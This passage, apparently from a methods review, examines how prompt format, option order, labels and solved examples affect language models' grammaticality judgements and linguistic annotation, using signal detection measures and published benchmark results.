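A researcher can also keep the question the same and change the form of the answer. In tests of grammaticality, the model is usually asked to answer yes or no about one sentence, choose between two sentences, or judge each sentence in a list. Hu and Levy, for example, asked for judgements of single sentences and of pairs.

A model's yes/no answer depends on its threshold for how good a sentence has to be to count as grammatical. Two models could rank 200 sentences in the same order and still disagree about dozens of them because one has a higher threshold. A forced choice doesn't require a threshold, but the order of the options can affect the answer. When a prompt lists several sentences, the model still gives a yes/no answer for each, but it can compare them with one another, and its earlier answers become part of the input for later ones.

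### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures a judge's ability to distinguish two kinds of item separately from the judge's tendency to say yes. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020) applies it to people judging sentences, and the calculations are the same for a language model.

The theory assumes that each sentence gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is acceptable. Acceptable sentences give more evidence on average than unacceptable ones, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The judge says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold produces more correct acceptances and more mistaken ones.

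The hit rate, H, is the share of acceptable sentences that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unacceptable sentences that the judge accepts. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", and the criterion, c, are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of sentence, and is 0 for a judge who can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive when the judge is reluctant to say yes and negative when the judge is inclined to say yes.

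In Huang and Ferreira's worked example, a judge accepts 20 of 25 acceptable sentences and 10 of 25 unacceptable ones. H is 0.8 and F is 0.4, which gives a d' of 1.10 and a c of −0.29, a mild lean towards yes. The invented model used earlier to explain balanced accuracy said yes to 76 of 80 grammatical sentences and 14 of 20 ungrammatical ones. It has nearly the same d' (1.12) but a much stronger lean towards yes, with a c of −1.08. Its balanced accuracy is only 62.5%, compared with 70% for Huang and Ferreira's judge, because balanced accuracy corrects for unequal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences but not for a lean towards one answer.

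People also tend to favour one answer, as Huang and Ferreira found when they analysed 20 English speakers' judgements of nouns ending in "-er". The speakers accepted 88% of the nouns that linguistic theory allows, such as "runner", and 45% of those it rules out, such as "arriver". Their d', which measures how well they distinguished the two kinds of noun, was 1.29. Their c, which measures bias, was −0.51, where a negative value means a bias towards accepting.

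Both formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for acceptable and unacceptable sentences. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold can change d' even when the judge's ability stays the same. The researcher then needs results at several thresholds, or confidence ratings, to separate the judge's ability from the threshold.

Sensitivity also measures only a model's answers, which may not reflect everything the model represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could judge the truth of statements with and without negation. Trained probes could distinguish true from false statements almost perfectly using any model's internal states, but the answers of several base models did not track whether the statements were true.

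### GPT-5.2 on claims about syntax

Catalán Gris and Gerdes (2026), in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the same material in all three forms. The items were claims about languages rather than sentences to judge. They took 235 claims from 11 syntax articles in the journal *Glossa*, counted them as true, and paired each with a false version. One true claim is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with a subject in the absolutive case. The false version replaces "absolutive" with "ergative", the case typical of subjects of transitive verbs. A second set of false claims negated the originals ("do not combine").

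The single-claim prompt contained instructions for GPT-5.2 to act as a linguistic fact-checker and give a verdict of true or false, a confidence score and a reason, but no solved examples. For the lists, the model received ten claims at a time, with instructions to judge each independently.

| Format | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 0.520 | 0.923 | 72.1% | 1.48 | 0.69 |
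| List of ten | 0.685 | 0.809 | 74.7% | 1.36 | 0.20 |

Catalán Gris and Gerdes call the first two measures recall and specificity. Recall is the hit rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. They did not calculate d' or c, but their figures are enough to calculate both if the evidence has the same spread for true and false claims.

When GPT-5.2 was given one claim at a time, it rejected nearly half of the true ones. Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute this more to caution than to lack of knowledge, but the model's d' of 1.48 supports them only in part. With that d' and a neutral threshold, it would judge 77% of the claims correctly. Caution therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points of its error, and the other 23 would remain without it.

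In lists, accuracy rose by 2.6 points although sensitivity (d') did not improve. By Huang and Ferreira's formula for sampling error, the two d' values have standard errors of about 0.15 and 0.13, so the difference of 0.12 between them could easily be due to chance. The criterion fell by 0.49, which is large relative to its standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.06. The change of format mostly made the model more willing to answer "true". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a task where models had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones.

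The list itself may not have caused the shift, because the instructions also changed. The list prompt told the model to allow interpretations that depend on a theoretical framework, which is a reason to accept more claims in any format. A list that mixes true and false claims may also suggest how common each kind is. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. When the prompt stated how common each answer was, most instruction-tuned models shifted their answers more than that information justified.

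In the third format, GPT-5.2 had to choose the more accurate of two claims. It chose the true claim 80.9% of the time when that claim came first and 78.3% when it came second. When the true claims were paired with the simple negations, the figures were 77.0% and 73.2%. Catalán Gris and Gerdes warn against comparing these accuracies with the 72.1% for single claims, because picking the better of two claims is easier than judging one alone.

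Signal detection theory allows a fairer comparison. In a forced choice, the judge compares two amounts of evidence. The average difference between them is d', and if they vary independently, the standard deviation of that difference is √2. An unbiased judge should therefore choose correctly with probability

Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. For a d' of 1.48 this is Φ(1.04), or about 85%. The model averaged 79.6% over the two orders, so pairing the claims did not reveal knowledge that the single questions had missed. Its slight preference for the first position explains almost none of the shortfall.

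The 85% prediction is approximate, since sampling error in d' alone could put it anywhere between 80% and 89%. The evidence about the two claims is also probably not independent. If a model has wrongly learned that Warlpiri's intransitive verbs take ergative subjects, it will misjudge both claims in that pair, and seeing them together will not help. If the evidence for each claim were an exact mirror image of the evidence for the other, the predicted accuracy would be Φ(d' / 2), or 77%. The observed accuracy lies between the two predictions.

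Catalán Gris and Gerdes also tested pairs of claims with no right answer. Given two unrelated true claims, GPT-5.2 chose the second 61% of the time. When both claims were false versions of the same original, one reworded and one simply negated, it chose the reworded version 62.1% of the time when that came first and 42.1% when it came second, according to their table. It therefore chose whichever came first about 60% of the time and, averaged over both orders, had almost no preference for either style. In their text, however, they report that it favoured the simple negation 56% to 62% of the time, which doesn't match the table. Between two unrelated false claims, the split was also about 60 to 40.

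The position preference in these controls is much stronger than in the pairs with one true claim, and its direction reverses depending on whether both claims are true or both are false. The pair prompt also asked for a separate verdict on each claim. Those verdicts would show whether the model identified both claims as false, but the published results for pairs include only preferences.

The study covers one model and one journal, and it used a single wording for each format, so the effect of the format can't be separated from the ordinary effects of rewording. Some of the false claims are also hard to call false, such as the claim that the ways of emphasising the truth of a statement in Spanish, English and German "appear related on a superficial level". GPT-5.2's output included the objection that a claim this vague is difficult to falsify, and Catalán Gris and Gerdes partly agree. The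 false claims were also drafted with help from GPT-5.2, which may have made them easier for it to detect. However, simple classifiers trained on the wording of a small sample did no better than 51%, so the false claims are not obvious from their style.

### Which way models lean

GPT-5.2's reluctance is the opposite of the yes-bias that Dentella and colleagues reported in older models. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) disputes their finding. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings in both directions, depending on the model. Its baseline is the lower of a model's accuracy on items where the right answer is yes and its accuracy on items where the right answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 0, whereas its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

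*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question asserts. Five models received the same items in several forms, from nine tasks based on legal texts. Three of the tasks were linguistic, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. In one task, the neutral question asked whether a contract clause was valid or void, and the other forms asked only about "valid". The table shows how often three of the models rejected the first option ("valid" in this task) across the 3,394 English items.

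| Form of the question | Rejecting answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid or void? | Void | 14% | 48% | 37% |
| Is it valid? | No | 41% | 63% | 63% |
| Do you agree that it is valid? | No | 33% | 62% | 58% |
| Do you disagree that it is valid? | Yes | 59% | 92% | 57% |

In Braun's counts, four of the five models lean towards "yes" when answering in English, although he concludes that models lean towards "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. A consistent model would say "no" to exactly one of the two questions "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?". GPT-4o said "no" 1.02 times per item on average, and the other four models said it between 0.70 and 0.80 times. Braun reached his conclusion by comparing the "no" answers to "Do you disagree?" with the "void" answers to the neutral question, although "no" to "Do you disagree?" means "valid".

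All five models rejected the first option more often in every yes/no form than in the neutral one. They may have been reluctant to endorse a claim, as GPT-5.2 was. Or they may have favoured the first option in the neutral question, which was always the option a later "yes" would accept. Braun used one prompt for each form, so his results can't separate these explanations. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

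Researchers can remove a constant bias from yes/no questions if the test uses minimal pairs and they can see the model's probabilities. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) asks a yes/no question about each sentence separately and compares the two probabilities of "Yes". A general bias towards yes raises both probabilities, so it has little effect on which is higher. The result no longer depends on the model's threshold for answering "Yes".

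### The order and labels of the options

A model that favours answer A may be favouring either the letter or the first position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that moving the correct answer from A to D can't separate these causes, because the letter and the position change together. According to *GYROval* (2026), researchers agree that the effect can be large but still dispute its direction.

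Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer at A for every question in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, then at B, C and D. These are the gaps in percentage points between a model's best and worst positions, in English and without solved examples:

| Model | Immediate answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
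| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Larger models were generally steadier, and models that reason at length before answering were steadier still. But the English results don't carry over to every language. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was 20.8 points.

The position of an option matters most when a model has little other information. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the four options for each question in a legal test, without the question. The model chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8% of the time. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. For the same reason, a model that handles ordinary agreement well may still depend on position when a pair tests a construction it hasn't learned.

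A model's answers can change with the order of the options even if it has no position bias. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of questions from the American law school admission test changed 25% to 30% of the results for small models and 0.5% to 6.2% for frontier models. Among the small models, about as many results went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which suggests that their answers were unstable rather than biased toward a position.

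Close comparisons can be unstable in large models too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had models choose the better of two summaries, then choose again with the order swapped. GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, for 24% of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%.

### Averaging over both orders

The standard remedy, counterbalancing, is to run each pair in both orders, as Pasternak did, and average the results. GYROval describes reordering the options as the only workable remedy for commercial models that return only text. The average no longer depends on where the researcher put the good sentences, but a strong preference for one position still lowers it. For example, a model with a d' of 1.48 would get 85% of pairs right if it had no such preference. If it leans one standard deviation towards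 A, it will be right 98% of the time when the good sentence is A and 52% when it is B, for an average of 75%.

Pasternak's rule for combining the log probabilities avoids this loss, because a constant preference for A adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels. If the model returns only text, the researcher can still estimate its sensitivity by applying z to each accuracy, adding the results and dividing the sum by √2.

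Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide that a model chooses the same letter regardless of what the options say. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, with no right answers. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with the options in one order and in all 20 with them reversed. Each option was therefore chosen 50% of the time on average, the same as for a model with no preference between them. In a grammar test, a model that always answered B would score exactly 50% averaged over both orders and look as if it were guessing.

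Won and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of items on which a model mostly gives the same letter in both orders of the answer options. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that share was 100% in a setup that left it little room to reason, so its answers there gave no information about its preferences. The share was 22% when it could reason before answering.

A model that almost always gives the same yes or no answer can also appear to have a position bias when the question compares two sentences. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) asked models whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2, for 1,508 pairs in both orders. One base model said yes to nearly everything, so it scored about 100% when the more stereotypical sentence came first and about 0% when it came second. A smaller one almost always said no. Only the raw answers show that both models were repeating one answer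 rather than favoring a position.

Removing order bias doesn't necessarily make the answers better. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), averaging the results for each order of the options with those for its reverse made answers more consistent, partly because the model chose the same wrong option more often. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models graded texts on a five-point scale. Balancing the order of the points brought their grades detectably closer to human ones in 8 of 12 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other four.

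In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) replaced the letters labelling the options with dashes, asked for the full text of the chosen option, and used a similarity score to match the reply to one of the options. Across 13 models, this cut the variance between different orders of the options to about a third, with little loss of accuracy. The matching step would need changing for minimal pairs, because a similarity score could easily confuse sentences as close as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The scorer would have to require an exact copy, and even then a model might correct the ungrammatical sentence while copying it.

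## Studies of models as linguistic annotators

Linguists increasingly use language models for annotation, which means labelling the words, clauses and constructions in real texts. An annotation prompt has to specify more than a prompt for a grammaticality judgement, which has only two possible answers. A tag set can contain over a hundred labels, a single sentence may need thirty of them, and each project defines its labels in its own way. A model can understand a sentence and still lose marks because it lacks the project's definitions or formats its answer incorrectly.

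### Tagging a sentence word by word

Base models continue text rather than follow instructions, so early researchers showed them the task through solved examples. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, tagged parts of speech with GPT-NeoX, a base model with 20 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. The prompt opens with ten solved examples. Each gives a sentence, then the same sentence with a tag after every word.
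2. The new sentence follows, without tags.
3. A program writes the first word of that sentence again and compares the model's probabilities for each of the 17 permitted tags as the next piece of text.
4. The program adds the most probable tag to the prompt, writes the second word after it, and repeats the comparison until every word has a tag.

In symbols, the tag for word sₜ is

ℓ̂ₜ = argmax P(ℓ | c, sₜ)

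where ℓ ranges over the permitted tags and c is everything in the prompt so far, including the words and tags already added. If a tag consists of several tokens, the method averages their log probabilities, so that long tags are not at a disadvantage.

GPT-NeoX tagged 83.6% of words correctly, averaged over five random sets of examples. Accuracy differed by 4.8 points between the best and worst sets. With no examples, accuracy was about 17%, compared with 6% for random guessing.

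GPT-J, a related model with 6 billion parameters, performed 84% worse when it had to produce the tags without repeating each word first. This must be a relative fall, from an accuracy of about 83% to about 13%, because 83% can't fall by 84 percentage points. Blevins and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that without the words the model has to keep track of its place in the sentence, and one missing or extra tag puts every later tag on the wrong word. Minor changes of layout, such as a different character between word and tag, made little difference.

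Layout errors also lowered the score of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, which wrote out whole tagged sentences without a program to enforce the layout. With ten examples, it scored 65.9% overall but 78.0% on the output before its first layout error.

### Changing the names of the labels

Blevins and colleagues then changed the tags in the solved examples and kept the categories the same.

| Labels in the examples | GPT-NeoX accuracy |
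|---|---|
| Original tags, such as NOUN and ADJ | 83.6% |
| English names, such as "adjective" | 78.1% |
| Arbitrary numbers from 11 to 27 | 62.0% |
| Original tags, swapped among the categories | 41.4% |

With swapped tags, the examples might label every noun ADJ and every adjective DET. The model's accuracy halved to 41%, but in 61% of its errors (36% of all words) it gave the word its usual tag instead of the new one. Counting either tag as correct, the model categorised about 77% of words correctly, almost the same as its score with English names. So the model could still recognise parts of speech, and most of the drop came from its failure to adopt the new names.

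The original tags had an advantage because GPT-NeoX's training text included sentences tagged in the same format, from datasets that linguists had put online, although Blevins and colleagues found none of their test sentences there. They suggest that the 5.4-point gap between the original tags and the English names measures the benefit of having the tags in the training text. This estimate is rough, since the training text must also have contained many grammar lessons that use English names such as "adjective".

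The result with numbers is better evidence of general knowledge. Nothing in the training text links 14 with adjectives, and ten sentences can't cover the vocabulary of the test, so the model must already have distinguished most of the word classes. *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*, Terra Blevins's own account of the work in The Gradient, cites later experiments in which larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters, learned better from swapped and substitute labels.

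### Nine annotation tasks with recent models

Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, most of them instruction-tuned, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*. They made 293 runs with 48 models on nine tasks, all in English or its historical varieties. Only eight models did all nine tasks, and the runs cover 198 of the 432 possible model-task combinations.

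Each request contains one marked word or phrase and the text around it. The model replies in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, with a label, a confidence estimate and a copy of the marked word. The copy lets the program catch answers about the wrong word, the kind of error that probably ruined GPT-J's bare lists of tags.

| Task | Possible answers | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Function of "like" in conversation | 5 labels | about 95% |
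| Type of adverbial -ing clause | 3 labels | about 98% |
| Standard spelling of Early Modern English words | open | 98.0% |
| Correction of "in", "on" and "at" in learners' speech | open | 93.6% |
| Part of speech in letters from 1690–1784 | 139 labels | about 97% |
| Identity of four Middle English nouns | 5 labels | over 99% |
| Dictionary form of Old English words | open | 98.7% |
| Singular or plural in Old English nouns | 2 labels | about 98% |
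| Positive or negative film review | 2 labels | 95.3% |

The task with "like" requires the most interpretation. Speakers can use the word to comment on what follows, as in "my friends have got like nose rings", or, at the end of a clause, on what came before. They can also use it to introduce speech, as in "the guy was like no no no", or only to fill a pause or organise the talk. The fifth label covers ordinary uses, such as the verb. Most errors were confusions between the pause-filling use and the two commenting uses. Tichý and colleagues attribute this largely to the transcripts, in which speakers interrupt each other and the punctuation does little to show where clauses end.

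Expert human annotators reached 98% on "like", according to the linguist who devised the categories. The best model scored 95%, but with only 115 items the sampling error of that score is 2 points, so the gap between the model and the experts could be due to chance. However, 95% is the best of many runs and probably overstates the model's accuracy a little. Price was a poor guide to quality on this task. Claude Fable 5.1 narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra, but the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than both.

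The -ing clauses come from news reports. The model has to distinguish clauses without their own subject ("Speaking to ABC News"), clauses that depend on a preposition ("by removing the jacket") and clauses with their own subject ("with debris washing up on beaches"). The best run disagreed with the reference labels on 6 of 318 clauses.

For the letters, accuracy conceals a weakness on rare tags. Precision is the share of a model's uses of a tag that are correct, and recall is the share of the words with that tag that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

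F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the tags, so a tag that occurs twice counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. The best macro F1 on the letters was about 87%, ten points below the best accuracy.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored lowest on the spelling task, at 32.35%, while the other models generally scored above 97%. The task was to return each word in standard spelling, so that "fallynge" becomes "falling". GPT-OSS-120B often returned a description of what to do, such as "normalization" or "no_change", and sometimes put the standard spelling in its explanation, which the scoring program didn't check. In the reference data, 5,548 of the 7,489 words need no change, so a program that copied every word would score 74%. The 32% score therefore doesn't measure how well the model knows English spelling.

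### Checking answers against a dictionary

Tichý and colleagues asked a model to give the headword for Old English words, such as "cuman" ("to come") for "com" ("came"). They added a program that checked each answer against a dictionary. If the dictionary had no such headword for that part of speech, the program sent the model up to 30 similar headwords and asked again.

Accuracy rose in all 13 runs that used this check, by a median of 6.5 points. The program intervened in 3,418 of 36,998 answers. It corrected 2,715 wrong answers and made 220 right answers wrong.

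In 560 of the corrected cases, the program only regularised the spelling, and the model gave no new answer. The rest of the gain is harder to interpret. A list of candidates turns an open question into multiple choice, so a model may have had the right word but not the dictionary's spelling, or it may have picked out a headword that it could not have produced. The check can also reject an expected answer, because the dictionary lacks some headwords that the reference labels use, such as "mann". A model that gives one of these has to choose again from a list that can't contain the expected answer.

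### Repeated runs and temperature

Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different labels. Tichý and colleagues measured this by computing Cohen's kappa between repeated runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Kimi K3 were more consistent than GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.8 27B.

Temperature is the setting that controls this randomness. At 0 the model takes the most probable token every time, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Tichý and colleagues tried six settings from 0 to 2 on the "like" task:

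| Model | Low and moderate settings | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Accuracy rises slightly from 0 to 1, to 82.6%; kappa 0.77–0.80 | At 1.5, both runs fail completely |
| GLM-5.1 | Accuracy 86–88% up to 1; kappa 0.89–0.92 | At 1.5, kappa 0.74; 28 of 345 replies fail |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Identical labels in every run at 0 and 0.5 | At 2, kappa 0.88; one reply fails |

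Gemini gave the same labels on every run at low temperatures but was less accurate than GLM, so agreement between runs doesn't guarantee correct labels. The failures at high temperatures came largely from malformed JSON. DeepSeek's zero accuracy at temperature 1.5 is another score that reflects the format of the answer rather than the analysis.

Tichý and colleagues do not systematically compare paraphrases of their prompts, and repeated runs of one prompt can't replace that comparison. Their prompt for film reviews is two sentences long, while the one for the letters contains the entire tag set and many examples. Because the task changes along with the prompt's length, comparing results across tasks doesn't show whether long prompts work better.

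### What solved examples add

In *Extracting Linguistic Information from Large Language Models*, Temesgen, Di Marco and Fraser (2025) varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to identify the subject, object and indirect object of one bracketed verb per sentence, in ten languages. Without examples, F1 was below 30% in most languages. One example of each sentence pattern (four in all for English) roughly doubled F1, and using three or five of each pattern added little.

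Temesgen and colleagues conclude from the zero-shot scores that the models have limited prior knowledge of the task. That may be true of the task as they set it, but four sentences can hardly teach a model what subjects and objects are, though they are enough to show it where the labels go and which relations count.

One zero-shot error partly fits this explanation. The sentence included "give me a call if you have any questions", with "have" as the verb in brackets. The model correctly labelled "you" as the subject, but it didn't label the object, "questions", and it marked "me" as an indirect object, which it is, but of "give". The model and the reference each have two labels, and only one matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The model lost marks both for missing the object and for labelling an object of the wrong verb.

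In other studies the benefit of examples was smaller. Schöffel and Garces Arias (2026), in *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs*, tagged parts of speech in three medieval languages with two open-weight models:

| Text | Gemma 3 12B, zero-shot | With examples | Phi-4 14B, zero-shot | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occitan | 62.5% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Catalan | 72.5% | 79.5% | 80.8% | 83.7% |
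| French | 82.5% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

The gains in this table run from 0.5 to 6.9 points, but Schöffel and Garces Arias report gains of 2.9 to 10.2 points in their text. The examples were nine isolated words with their tags, such as "seyor" (a noun) and "volch" (a verb), drawn from all three languages. They couldn't show how context decides between two tags. The longer prompt also included advice to consider agreement and word order and a warning about variable spelling, so the examples may not account for all of the gains.

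Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero (2026), in *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages*, went up to 500 examples. Here an example is a single word with its dictionary form and tag, taken in order from the beginning of a text. These are the part-of-speech accuracies on about 300 words per language from different texts:

| Language | Model | 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | GPT-4o | 81.1 | 83.3 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
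| Greek | Mistral Large | 80.1 | 55.6 | 78.1 | 77.8 |
| Armenian | GPT-4o | 78.1 | 79.8 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| Armenian | Mistral Large | 66.9 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
| Georgian | GPT-4o | 75.4 | 73.2 | 80.9 | 84.2 |
| Georgian | Mistral Large | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 86.9 |
| Syriac | GPT-4o | 39.6 | 54.9 | 63.1 | 71.1 |
| Syriac | Mistral Large | 36.2 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 72.8 |

Five examples lowered Mistral Large's score on Greek by nearly 25 points, and the score was still below the zero-shot level with 500. Each score has a sampling error of less than 3 points, which is too little to explain the drop. The five examples were consecutive words, so they illustrated at most five of the roughly 60 tags. The model may have relied too heavily on those tags, but Vidal-Gorène and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

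Syriac shows most clearly how examples can teach a convention. Syriac attaches prepositions and conjunctions to the next word, and the reference labels separate the parts with an @ sign, so the tag for a particle joined to a noun is PART@NOUN. Of the 301 test words, 140 have labels with an @ sign. A model that never used the sign could score at most 53%, however well it understood the text. GPT-4o scored below 53% without examples and well above it with 50 examples.

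Even the zero-shot prompts explained the @ sign with an example and listed every permitted tag. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues expected the list to prevent invented tags, but neither they nor Schöffel and Garces Arias tested a prompt without one, so how much a tag list helps remains unknown. After a limited manual check, Vidal-Gorène and colleagues concluded that misplaced @ signs often misaligned the models' output tables, which lowered scores even when the analysis was correct. They recommend JSON instead, although GPT-OSS-120B's spelling results show that a model can also put the wrong content in a JSON field.

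### Definitions, roles and surface wording

If examples work partly by showing conventions, a written guide to the conventions should help too. Tichý and colleagues compared two prompts on the letters, one containing the full guide to the tag set, with its notes on rare and ambiguous cases, and the other containing a set of tagged letters. Accuracy was about the same, but macro F1 was about 10% higher with the tagged letters. This may be because the tagged letters show how these annotators used a rare tag, while the guide explains what it means in general.

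The evidence on definitions is unclear for more interpretive labels. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) classified evaluative sentences from TED talks by whether they express feelings, judge people's behaviour or assess things. They tested three prompts on one Qwen model and got F1 scores of 0.24, 0.43 and 0.49.

These differences are large, but no single element of the prompts can explain them. Imamovic and colleagues describe the second prompt as zero-shot in one place and as having examples in another. The best-performing prompt, as printed in their appendix, doesn't define the categories, though it includes an instruction to rely on "the definitions above". It also calls the third category "appraisal" at first and "appreciation" later. If the appendix is accurate, the prompt with no definitions did best, the one with long definitions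 came second and the one with short definitions came last. The prompts also differed in the role they assigned and in whether they included an instruction to reason step by step.

Social scientists have run better-controlled comparisons, mostly with non-linguistic labels. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) varied the definitions, output type, requests for explanation and length of the prompts they gave to three older models. Asking for a numerical score instead of a label made every model less accurate and less likely to answer in the required form. The best combination of the other features depended on the task.

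In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) tested newer models and separated the content of a prompt from its presentation. They started from three codebooks that researchers had written to tell human annotators how to sort messages sent by players in economics experiments. One defines promises, and the other two define levels of strategic thinking. With the codebooks used almost unchanged as prompts, the models reached 82–88% agreement with human labels.

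Çelebi and Penczynski then removed or shortened parts of the codebooks. The level of detail in the instructions mattered a lot for annotating strategic thinking, a technical idea that training text rarely explains. For promises, a familiar idea, the choice of model mattered more than the level of detail. The two smaller models did not improve significantly with the full codebook, and extra detail sometimes made them perform worse.

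Changes to formatting, role and wording had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 and only marginal effects on its small version. The two Qwen models were more sensitive, but the same change could help in one case and hurt in another. This agrees with Liu and Reiter's finding that giving a model the role of linguist made little difference to its acceptability judgements. However, the test included only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, so it left out the borderline cases where wording would probably matter most.

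The distinction between familiar and technical labels should also apply to linguistics. A model's training data includes a great deal about nouns, so defining "noun" in the prompt adds little new information. The model is unlikely to have learned that a project marks attached particles with an @ sign, so the prompt has to include that convention.

### Errors that are differences of convention

Temesgen and colleagues instruct the model to label only the rightmost word of an object that has several words. In the sentence that ends "if you have any questions concerning the attached guaranties", the object of "have" runs from "any" to "guaranties", so the rule selects "guaranties". But the reference label is on "questions", because the labels come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated texts that marks the main word of each phrase. A model that followed the instruction exactly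 would therefore be marked wrong.

The two rules give the same result for "any questions" and any other phrase that ends with its main noun, but different results when something follows that noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet", where the main noun is "keys" and the rightmost word is "cabinet".

Suppose an invented model can find the complete object in every one of 100 sentences. In 20 of them the object is a single word, in 50 it is a phrase that ends with its main noun, and in 30 the phrase continues after the main noun. The reference always marks the main noun, and the model follows whatever definition the prompt gives:

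| Definition of "object" in the prompt | Answer for the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phrase | any questions concerning the attached guaranties | 20% |
| The rightmost word of the phrase | guaranties | 70% |
| The main noun, without anything that follows it | questions | 100% |

The model analyzes the sentences the same way in all three rows. None of the definitions specifies which phrase is the object of "have", and the model must identify that phrase to give any of the three answers. The score rises by 80 points only because the form of the answer comes to match the reference.

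In the real experiment, the model labeled no word of this object, so its answer doesn't show whether the faulty rule hurt its performance. A researcher can find out by sorting the errors. If a clearer definition of the main noun corrects all the phrases with something after that noun and leaves other errors unchanged, the problem was the convention. If the model also chooses objects of the wrong verb, as it did with "me", the clearer definition won't fix those errors.

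Tichý and colleagues found many disagreements of this kind in their own results. In the Old English task, most of the best runs' errors involved "to handa", a possessive phrase containing the noun for "hand". The reference labels count the noun as plural. The models' explanations include the argument that its form is more probably a dative singular, which Tichý and colleagues consider sound. Accepting this argument would raise the best score from about 98% to over 99%, as would adding an instruction to the prompt to treat the phrase as plural.

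The spelling task has similar cases. The reference changes "oft" to "often", although "oft" has its own dictionary entry, and "Gayle" could become either "gaol" or "jail". But some disagreements are failures to follow instructions. The prompt told models to leave proper names alone, and the best model still changed "Iuppyter" to the modern spelling, "Jupiter".

The reference labels for the film reviews are based on the reviewer's overall verdict on the film, but the model has only a sentence or so to judge. "Light, cute and forgettable" is labelled positive, but two models called it negative because "forgettable" outweighs the mild praise, which is a reasonable reading of the words. To match the label, a model would have to guess that the reviewer had liked the film anyway.

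Some reference labels are wrong. In three places, the Old English data assign "fet", meaning "feet", to the word for a vessel. Tichý and colleagues found 2 incorrect and 15 debatable labels among the -ing clauses. Together, these are nearly three times as many as the 6 disagreements in the best run. A model would have to reproduce the 2 mistakes to score 100% on those clauses.

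## Experiments that compare prompted answers with string probabilities

An annotation study compares a model's answers with human labels. When researchers can see a model's probabilities, they can also compare its answers with the probabilities it gives the same sentences. If a model gives the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair the higher probability but chooses the ungrammatical one when asked, the error probably comes from the question, because the model has learned something that separates the two sentences. Commercial models often return only text, so most recent comparisons use open-weight models.

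### Three scores for one pair

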